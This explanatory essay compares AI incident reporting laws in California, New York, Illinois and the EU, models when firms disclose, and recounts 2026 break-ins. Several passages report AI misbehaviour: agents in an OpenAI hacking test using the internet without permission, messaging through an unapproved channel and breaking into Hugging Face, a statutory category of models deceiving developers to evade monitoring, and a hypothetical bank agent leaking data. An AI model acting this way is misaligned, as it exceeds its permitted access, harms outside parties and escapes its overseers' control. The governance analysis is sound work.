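# Do Overlapping Incident Reporting Duties Help People Learn from AI Failures or Discourage Disclosure?

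## What incident reports are for, and how several duties might help or hurt

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling an outside body, usually a government agency, that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm, so that people outside the company involved can learn from the failure. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have had such reporting systems for years, and lawmakers have recently begun to write similar duties for AI. A company whose AI system fails may have to report the same event to several authorities, each with its own definition, deadline and form. These overlapping duties might reveal more failures because more agencies are looking for them, but they might also leave regulators with late reports that contain little detail because lawyers wrote them to protect the company.

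An incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when hospital software recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse catches the error. Not everyone uses these definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but acknowledges that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy definitions require actual harm, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports, also includes "near harm". Statutes are narrower and differ from one another. The EU AI Act deals mainly with harm that has happened, while California's SB 53 also covers some deception by a model before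 anyone is harmed.

Reports also differ in who makes them and why. Dixon and Frase (2024) distinguish three kinds of reporting in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In mandatory reporting, the law requires an organisation to report. In voluntary reporting, an agency or professional group invites reports. Citizen reporting comes from members of the public, journalists and watchdogs. Reporting is confidential when the recipient knows or can learn who reported but protects the reporter's identity, and mandatory reports can be confidential too. EU aviation rules, for example, combine mandatory reporting with non-punitive treatment of the reporter and the removal of identifying details (*Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026).

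### Five steps from a failure to a fix

A failure at one company can make others safer only if someone detects it, reports it, analyses it, shares the lesson and fixes the weakness. Any of these steps can fail even if the others work.

AI failures can be hard to detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. The signs of a failure may also be split among different firms (the developer, the cloud provider, the business that built a product on the model), so that no firm sees all of them. When harm is spread thinly over many users, it may not trigger an alert at any company.

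Incidents can go unreported even when the law requires reporting. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. They expect reporting to work better when companies and regulators both want to solve the problem, or when the rules give some protection to those who report.

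Someone then has to interpret the reports. A question such as "What went wrong with the system?" may draw an uninformative answer unless an investigator follows up, and Sidhu and colleagues stress that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. Analysis also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably larger.

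An agency that understands a failure may still not share what it learned, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues suggest letting agencies pass anonymised findings to other developers. Even if everyone learns the lesson, though, nothing may change. Dixon and Frase contrast the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates the causes of crashes but can only recommend changes, with the highway safety regulator NHTSA, which can enforce standards.

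Because losses multiply along this chain, only about a third of failures would end in a fix if each step succeeded four times in five. An additional reporting duty acts directly on one step, and perhaps affects a second by giving companies a reason to look harder for failures. Whether it helps overall depends on its effect on the other three.

### The case for several duties

Every reporting law leaves out some incidents. A law about deaths and injuries doesn't cover discrimination in hiring, and a law about personal data doesn't cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Where laws overlap, one may cover an event that another's definition excludes.

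Dixon and Frase make a related argument for running mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting side by side, which they call hybrid reporting. Mandatory reporting misses whatever lies outside the regulator's scope, voluntary reporting tends to bring in few reports, and citizen reporting depends on what the press and public happen to notice. But their argument counts against using several definitions. They want one authority to set minimum requirements that other agencies then adapt, and they warn that state-by-state or sector-by-sector rules yield data that nobody can combine. Their example is American hospitals. More than half the states based their mandatory reporting on a common list of serious events, but some copied the list, some altered it and some wrote their own, and no sound national dataset resulted.

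Expertise is another reason to involve more than one agency. A medical AI failure calls for people who know medicine, and a theft of credentials calls for security specialists. Bommasani and colleagues want reports to reach agencies with authority and knowledge in the relevant field. Several agencies would then need to read the reports, but it isn't obvious that each needs a separate filing, since one agency could receive a report and pass it on.

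Separate reporting duties can protect against neglect by a single agency. Agencies run short of staff, change priorities, or grow close to the companies they oversee. If the only agency that receives a report does nothing with it, the failure stays as hidden as if the company had never reported it. A second agency with its own legal right to a report can act when the first does not, provided it reads its copy and does not assume that the first is handling the matter. It can also compare what the company told each agency and ask it to explain any differences.

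### The case against

The people who know enough to write a report are often the people trying to contain the incident. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes such work as resource-intensive and done under time pressure. It warns that deadlines which presuppose a finished analysis of causes will produce premature and unreliable reports. Even one or two deadlines can cause problems. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, treats late reporting as a systemic problem under European rules that allow 72 hours for personal data breaches and 24 hours for an early warning of some cyber incidents. One cause it identifies is the mismatch between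 what forensic investigators produce and what the legal form requires. When there are several forms, staff must translate their findings for each one while they still only partly understand the event. Bommasani and colleagues want reports consolidated to avoid reporting fatigue, the falling attention that sets in when people must write or read too many of them.

Lawyers are likely to control what incident reports say. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than sixty lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others about what happens after a cyberattack. Companies routinely put outside lawyers in charge of the response, and one large security firm said such lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. Companies do this to gain legal privilege, a rule that keeps certain documents out of court. Showing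 a document to an outsider can forfeit that protection, so lawyers often refuse to give regulators, insurers or the police anything in writing about the breach.

This stems from the fear that a frank report will become evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, describes companies suppressing forensic findings to avoid creating proof of their own negligence, and finds no reason to expect AI to be different. The interviews do not show how much overlapping duties add to the problem. Companies would fear lawsuits even if there were only one regulator, but each additional filing gives another agency a document that a plaintiff might obtain.

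Reporting thresholds, the levels of harm or risk at which a duty to report begins, can discourage disclosure in two ways. A threshold is meant as a minimum, but a cautious legal department may report only what the law requires. The Frontier Model Forum worries about thresholds that are too low. It distinguishes incident reporting, a one-way notice to an authority after a defined event, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments that depends on trust. It argues that near misses and early warnings usually belong in the exchange. If a broad mandatory trigger covers them too, an engineer who mentions a worrying test result to a colleague at another company may set off a legal duty, which makes it safer to say nothing.

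The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in narrow triggers. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements, but it publishes no figures for those improvements and gives no example of a broad trigger stopping anyone from sharing information. Still, Bommasani and colleagues, who are mostly academics, also recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have buried important reports among trivial ones. They would widen the criteria later, as evidence comes in.

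CSET has moved the other way, and its January 2025 follow-up proposes standard contents for mandatory reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite it as an argument for making all incidents reportable, including near misses. The disagreement is about whether companies will disclose near misses more readily when the law requires it or when it protects them for doing so. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) favours protection, and suggests limiting liability or giving credit for good faith when firms volunteer near misses.

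### When a company reports

These arguments pull against each other, and a simple formula shows how. Let q be the chance that an incident comes out even though the company hides it. Let S be the extra loss the company then suffers in fines, lawsuits and lost customers, and D the cost of reporting, including staff time, legal fees and the exposure that a filing creates. A company that cares only about money reports when

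q × S > D

Suppose, with invented figures, that one regulator has a 10% chance of discovering a hidden incident, that discovery would cost the company $10m, and that reporting would cost it $2m. The expected loss from hiding the incident is $1m, so the company hides it. If three regulators each have an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one finds the incident is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The expected loss from hiding rises to $2.71m, so the company reports. But if each of the two extra filings adds $0.5m of legal exposure, reporting costs $3m and the company hides the incident again.

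| Regulators (illustration) | q | q × S | D | The company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | $1.00m | $2.0m | hides |
| Three, extra filings free | 27.1% | $2.71m | $2.0m | reports |
| Three, each extra filing adds $0.5m | 27.1% | $2.71m | $3.0m | hides |
| Five, each extra filing adds $0.5m | 41.0% | $4.10m | $4.0m | reports |

The last row is a reason not to draw a general rule about the right number of regulators, because the result depends on small changes in quantities that nobody has measured for AI. It also assumes that the agencies learn of failures independently. If three agencies all learn of failures from the same newspaper, q stays close to 10%. But each law may carry its own fine for silence, which would raise S.

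*The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) models the same decision more fully for cyber breaches. In the model, a regulator oversees two firms with connected systems, so a breach at one can spread to the other. When a firm reports a breach, the authority can warn others and reduce the spread. The reporting firm bears the cost of disclosure but gets almost none of that benefit, so the regulator needs random audits and fines for any unreported breaches they uncover.

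In Laube and Böhme's 2015 workshop version, a firm that reports a breach pays D. A firm that hides it and gets caught pays D anyway, because the breach is now known, plus a fine F. Reporting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of an audit is at least D ÷ (D + F), which is the formula above with S equal to D + F. In the illustration, F would be $8m and the audit chance would have to reach 20%. When D rises to $3m, the required chance rises to 27.3%, just above the 27.1% that three regulators provide.

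In the model, firms that face any disclosure cost do not report breaches if there are no audits, however large the fine. If the fine equals the disclosure cost, the regulator must audit half of all firms. Germany had 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so a law covering them would have needed over 40,000 audits at that rate. A larger fine reduces the number of audits needed, but auditors cannot distinguish a firm that concealed a breach from one that never noticed it, so both face the larger fine. Laube and Böhme conclude that such laws may struggle to produce a net social benefit, even on optimistic assumptions about what authorities do with the reports. The laws are most likely to succeed where breaches spread easily, disclosure costs little, firms detect most breaches and the authority is good at passing on what it learns.

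A duty to report can also change what firms spend money on. In the companion model in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), firms spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, though some enforcement practices may shift their priorities back towards prevention.

### How much to write

In Laube and Böhme's model, firms either report truthfully or stay silent. Real companies can also choose how much to write. Defensive reporting means reporting the least the law demands, in words chosen to limit legal exposure, and the same calculation explains its appeal. A company will include a damaging detail if the chance of being caught omitting it, times the penalty, exceeds the legal exposure the detail creates. That chance may be fair for the basic fact that an incident happened. It is usually small for an engineer's suspicion about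 the cause, since a regulator can seldom show that the company knew more than it wrote, and disclosing the suspicion creates a large legal exposure. So even a penalty high enough to make a company report an incident may yield a report with little useful information.

Interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that reports start losing detail before anyone fills in a form. Law firms increasingly tell forensic investigators not to write a final report, and often tell them not to recommend improvements. The company then has less to disclose and less to learn from, which harms both the second and the last of the five steps. Pressure to disclose quickly may add to the temptation to withhold information. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes critics' argument that prompt public disclosure exposes weaknesses before a firm can repair them,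 which gives the firm a motive to manipulate what it says about the incident.

Overlapping duties can push a company to disclose less or more. A company that must file three reports has to keep them consistent, and the easiest way is to send every agency the shortest text that satisfies all three laws. But if the agencies share information, they are more likely to notice what is missing.

### Why report counts mislead

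The number of reports a law brings in does not by itself show how well the law works, because it is the number of incidents multiplied by the share anyone detects and the share of those that companies report. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 incidents occur in one year, and companies detect half and report 40% of what they detect. The regulator receives 20 reports. The next year 80 incidents occur, companies detect 60% and report three-quarters of those, and the regulator receives 36. Reports have risen by 80%, which a newspaper would probably describe as a surge in AI failures, but incidents have fallen by a fifth.

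Real incident counts also depend on whether reporting is required. Dixon and Frase compare two systems that covered New York hospitals at about the same time. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state. The systems used different definitions, so the gap doesn't measure concealment, but the smaller figure couldn't show how safe New York's hospitals were. Crash counts for cars with driver assistance or automated driving show a similar jump. Between 2016 and 2021, NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance. After it ordered companies to report crashes in 2021, it recorded 522 in under two years. More such cars were on the road by then, and the order covered more kinds of system, but Dixon and Frase reasonably attribute much of the increase to the order.

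A fall in reported cases is also hard to interpret. New York used its hospital reports to write new rules on surgery on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, and reported cases fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. Dixon and Frase count this as a success for mandatory reporting. It may be one, but the figures are small and come from the hospitals' own reports, so the same decline would have appeared if hospitals had left a few more cases unreported.

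Overlapping duties can also lead to double counting, since one failure may produce a filing under each law. In September 2023, the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports about 547 separate incidents. Government agencies that do not share case numbers would struggle to remove such duplicates, and Sidhu and colleagues note that the field has not settled whether a fault that recurs in many deployments is one incident or many.

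*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends public support for independent databases, partly so that officials can check industry reports against them. If an outside database holds serious cases that no company reported, the official count is too low. The severity of the reports is another clue. A rise in near misses while deaths and injuries stay flat suggests more open reporting rather than more danger, as long as the threshold for reporting has not changed.

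## The AI reporting duties that now overlap

AI companies in the United States and the European Union face five main sets of reporting rules. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score borrowers. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. It sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it.

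The state laws bind only frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A hospital or bank that only uses such a model has no duty under them. The EU Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or model and put it on the market, from deployers, which use it. Article 73 involves both, while Article 55 binds only providers, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out.

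| Law | Who reports what | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Confidentiality | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for 24-hour notices | $1m per violation | Exempt from public records law | 1 January 2026 |
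| New York RAISE Act | Same | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour notices as in California | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | Exempt from public records law | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | State emergency management agency and attorney general; 24-hour notices as in California | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | Exempt from public records law | 1 January 2027 |
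| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems: serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authority | Administrative fines | Authorities must protect trade secrets | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk: serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | EU AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Authorities must protect trade secrets | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

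Article 73 is formally in force, but it will have almost no practical effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment the EU adopted in 2026, postponed those rules.

### What California counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53, in the copy that the legal publisher Counsel Stack provides, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
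2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Someone dies or suffers a bodily injury because of a loss of control over a frontier model.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The second and fourth kinds depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or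 user. An AI agent that stole $900m on its own would therefore probably not qualify as the second kind.

The whistleblower part of SB 53, which FindLaw reproduces, contains a second, slightly wider definition. Under it, a theft of model weights counts if it leads to property damage, even if it injures nobody. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but commentators sometimes mistakenly quote it as the test for what the company must report.

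A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to incidents that already qualify as critical, and the first and third of the four kinds require someone to have died or been injured. If a developer learned that thieves had copied its model's weights and were about to use them to hurt people, the 24-hour duty, read literally, would not arise until they had hurt someone, unless one of the other two kinds applied.

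The report can be very brief. The reporting section, also in Counsel Stack's copy, requires the state's form to cover four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The list doesn't include causes, earlier warnings or repairs. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also file reports, through a portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

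These reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain them through a public records request. Companies still have reason to write defensively, because the reporting section does not bar the use of reports in court and lets the office or the attorney general share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

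### What anyone could learn from the annual report

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

If two developers reported three incidents in a year, the office could state the total and say that two involved deception, one involved a loss of control, and two arose from internal use. Legislators would learn that such incidents happen. An engineer at a third company would want to know how the model deceived its developer, which monitor missed it, and how anyone eventually noticed, but developers are not asked for these details on the form. If a developer volunteers them, the office may still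 have to withhold them, because a description of how a model evaded a monitor could also help someone repeat it.

Anonymity is also hard to preserve. So few companies train models of this size that a detailed account of a failure would often identify the company responsible, even without naming it. The office could avoid this by writing in general terms, but then engineers would learn little from the account.

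A report of zero incidents would be even harder to interpret, because developers may have missed or hidden some, and other serious events may have fallen outside the four kinds. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) present the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. They argue that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, but the four-item form makes this difficult.

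New York and Illinois give their agencies more discretion. Their annual reports must also include any recommended changes to the law and whatever the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so an agency could explain a pattern it spotted. But New York's first report is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

### How the state laws converged

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1bn in damage, as Sidhu and colleagues recount. The final, amended version, which the governor signed in March 2026, adopts California's four kinds of incident. It also cuts the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m for a first violation and from $30m to $3m for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois then copied the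 four kinds almost word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common regulatory model for the states.

The three laws now share a computing threshold, a four-item form, a 24-hour rule for emergencies and an exemption from public records law. All three let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state recognises as equivalent. A developer could send nearly the same incident report to all three states.

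The main difference is timing. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover the incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives them 72 hours from when they either determine that an incident has occurred or know enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it has. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the clock starts only with the reasonable belief, and the report must go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. From January, a developer active in all three states will in practice have three days to write its account. California allows more time for investigation, but few companies are likely to use it to write a second, fuller version, since any difference between the two would invite questions.

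Early deadlines do less damage when the law requires a follow-up report, but none of the three laws requires one. Each lets the developer decide whether to amend its report. A company could file what it knew on the third day, learn the cause in the third week, and never report it to the state.

The penalties are also small beside what reporting may cost. In California and Illinois, the penalty for failing to report applies only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500m in annual revenue, although smaller ones have the same duty. In the earlier illustration, a report costs a large developer $2m. With a single fine of $1m, reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is at least 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%. Three such fines, one from each state, lower that threshold to 40%, or to 50% if each of the two extra filings adds $0.5m in cost. On these invented numbers, the overlap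 makes reporting more attractive, though a company that expects to escape notice would still stay silent. For a company with $20bn in turnover, the largest EU fine, at 3%, would be $600m, which would lower the threshold to about 0.3%.

The Illinois law describes its obligations as "cumulative" with those under any other law, so reporting to California or to a banking regulator doesn't excuse a developer from reporting to Illinois.

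Because the state laws have converged, they also share the same gaps. The computing threshold is based on how a company trained a model, an imperfect guide to what the model can do. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm using a model below the threshold, the state laws would not require anyone to report it. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models, but New York's law does not.

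### The European rules ask for more

The EU Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death qualifies, and so does a hiring system unlawfully rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity. No state law on frontier models would cover the hiring case.

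Under Article 73, a provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report any other reportable incident. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. For some providers, the Digital Omnibus changed the recipient from national authorities to the EU AI Office but did not change the deadlines.

The code of practice adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. It also requires much more detail than the state forms do. A signatory must describe the chain of events, the harm, the evidence that its model was involved, and its response, and must analyze the root cause. It must then update the report at least every four weeks while the incident continues and file a final version within 60 days of resolving it. An early report can therefore be brief, since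 later updates can add the missing detail.

However, fuller reports are not necessarily independent. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU rules do not require an outside investigation, so the developer still provides most of the explanation of its own failure.

### Near misses and harm that has not happened

The state and EU definitions differ most over events that have not yet hurt anyone. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights and do nothing with them, none of the three states requires a report, while a signatory of the EU code has five days to tell the AI Office. If a model hides its actions from its developer during ordinary internal work, the states may require a report when the EU does not. The states require one if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but the event has not caused the kind of harm that would make it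 a serious incident in the EU. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, California officials said the event fell below their threshold, but OpenAI notified EU authorities.

California's fourth kind of incident is also narrow. It covers only deception of the developer, so it excludes a model that deceives a customer. It also excludes a model that breaks out of a test environment without misleading anyone, however alarming the escape.

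Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that SB 53's deception clause was the only trigger in either SB 53 or the EU Act that clearly operates before harm. They built an eight-step procedure for deciding which incidents warrant an international response and tried it on ten real or constructed cases. Five cases qualified for full escalation, two qualified for an alert, and the procedure discarded three. Although the procedure has a step for near misses, it discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers themselves classed as a near miss. The researchers chose the cases and judged their own procedure, so the exercise can show how rules miss incidents but not how often.

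Their cases also show that harm is difficult to report when it builds up slowly. At its peak, the Grok chatbot generated about 6,700 sexualised images of people an hour without their consent. Any one image might rank as a moderate harm, and neither SB 53 nor the EU Act has a working rule for adding them together. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That pattern has no start date or single event to describe on a form. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and issue an alert when losses exceed a set tolerance. This would first require agreed categories, since AI companies currently measure such harms differently.

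None of these laws imposes a clear duty to report an ordinary near miss, such as when a nurse catches a dangerous dose from hospital software. The EU code defines near misses, but companies are mainly expected to consider them when deciding whether a model's safety case still holds. A near miss is most likely to reach the AI Office if it leads the company to revise its safety documents, and the company itself decides whether a revision is needed.

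### Twenty other jurisdictions

Outside California and the EU, AI-specific duties are scarce. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* finds no other jurisdiction with a mandatory scheme as of May 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looks in more detail, at individual provisions in laws, guidance, strategies and bills. Its sample includes the EU, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and excludes the United States and China.

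They recorded 105 entries on serious incident reporting. Only 27 were provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting, and the other 78 were confirmed absences. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, including France and Germany, which rely on EU law. Of the 27 provisions:

- Six state a deadline in hours or days. These are two sets of Indian cybersecurity guidelines (six hours each), a Brazilian rule for the courts (72 hours), Article 73, the Digital Omnibus and the EU code.
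- The other 21 set no clock of their own. Some use words such as "promptly" or "without undue delay", and others leave the period to future rules.
- Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report.
- Three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are the EU's and the third is the Brazilian courts' rule, which concerns public bodies.

None of the 27 requires anyone to report near misses. South Korea's guidance for banks and insurers comes closest. It calls for a report when there is concern that a serious AI incident may occur, but it is voluntary.

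The figures describe the texts of the provisions, not how often anyone files a report. Still, they suggest that a company operating around the world is unlikely to be overwhelmed by AI incident forms. Eight of the provisions send AI incidents through existing channels for cybersecurity, financial crime, privacy or online safety. Schwab and colleagues see sense in this, since the regulator already knows the companies and has powers over them. But they worry that these channels keep their original reporting criteria, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported.

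### One failure at a bank

A hypothetical failure shows how these duties combine with older ones. A bank operates in California and New York. It has a New York banking licence, a subsidiary in Frankfurt and shares that trade in the United States. Its AI agent runs on another company's frontier model. One weekend the agent sends the records of 300,000 customers, 120,000 of them German, to an outsider, then locks the payment system in all three places for 30 hours. The failure injures nobody and costs far less than $1bn.

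| Rule | Deadline for the bank | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after learning of it; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report within a month of the latest update | BaFin, the German financial regulator |
| US federal banking rule | 36 hours after determining that a serious disruption has occurred | The bank's main federal regulator |
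| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 72 hours after learning of the leak | The German data protection authority; customers too, if the risk to them is high |
| New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies | 72 hours after determining that a reportable incident has occurred | Department of Financial Services |
| SEC disclosure rule for listed companies | 4 business days after deciding that the incident is material to investors | The public, through a securities filing |
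| California breach law | 30 days after discovery; a copy to the state within 15 days of telling customers | Customers and the attorney general |
| New York breach law | 30 days after discovery | Customers and several state agencies |

Seven rules may set a reporting deadline, though none was written for AI. Some deadlines run from when the bank learns of the event and others from when it reaches a conclusion about it, so a bank that is slow to reach a conclusion has longer to report under the second group. Lawyers might also dispute some details, such as whether New York's cybersecurity rule, which covers unauthorised acts against a company's systems, applies to the actions of an agent that the bank itself installed.

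NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, would normally also require an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. For banks, DORA replaces those duties. The German customers and the 30-hour halt are enough to make this a major incident under that law. According to Gomez and colleagues, DORA's size thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients and a duration of more than 24 hours. A cloud company that hosts the agent might still have to report under NIS2 if its own services failed.

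The AI laws add very little. The bank did not train the model, so it is not a frontier developer, and the three state laws do not apply to it. They apply to the model's developer, but the event fits none of the four kinds of incident they cover. Nobody stole the weights or suffered an injury, and the losses are too small to count as a catastrophe. Even if the agent hid its actions from the bank's staff, it deceived the developer's customer rather than the developer. Article 73 would not apply either, because the EU's list of high-risk uses does not include running payments, though it does include assessing people's creditworthiness.

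The remaining duty, under Article 55, falls on the model's developer. It might have to report the leak to the AI Office because the leak may infringe customers' right to data protection, which EU law treats as fundamental. If the developer has signed the code, it would have 15 days to report, or five if the leak counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. But the developer may know nothing about the leak unless the bank tells it.

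When an AI system fails at an ordinary business, most of the overlap is among older laws on data, finance and cybersecurity. AI laws overlap with one another mainly in rare, extreme events involving the few companies that train frontier models. If a model escaped its developer's control and killed someone, that developer would soon owe reports to California, New York, Illinois and probably the AI Office. The three state reports could be almost identical, so this overlap is one of the easier ones to manage.

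The same duties can also leave a failure unreported. Suppose instead that the agent causes no breach or outage, but for six months wrongly delays payments from customers with foreign-sounding names. Unless the losses grow large or a customer sues, probably none of the seven reporting deadlines applies. The state AI laws do not cover this failure, and Article 73 does not cover payment systems. The bank might not tell anyone, even though other banks would benefit more from hearing about this failure than about an outage that had already made the news.

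The same gap affects lessons that depend on several cases. If one model caused similar leaks at ten banks, each bank would report its leak to its own regulators. Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining such reports across companies and models in any of their twenty jurisdictions. The model's developer might see the connection first, but only if the banks told it what had happened.

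## The 2026 AI agent break-ins and what the reporting laws caught

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, but nobody had told them to attack another company. The break-in became public because Hugging Face and OpenAI each chose to publish what they knew. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but its reporting duty played no part in making the break-in public. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins over the next two weeks.

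### How the Hugging Face break-in came out

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after its agents cause an outage, and later resumes testing |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having detected and stopped the intrusion, tells the public |
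| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects their activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

Hugging Face caught the intruder without help from OpenAI, through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model the system used. It had informed law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists.

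OpenAI (2026) went public five days later. It said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's network, but its alert came three days after Hugging Face had gone public. In the meantime, the agents were still breaking into parts of OpenAI's network.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the team that spotted the unauthorised internet use in May also saw an agent exchanging messages through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what those messages meant, so they fixed the immediate security problems and let testing resume. This complicates any law whose deadline runs from "discovery", because it is unclear whether discovery happens when one team sees the signs or when the people who can stop the tests understand them.

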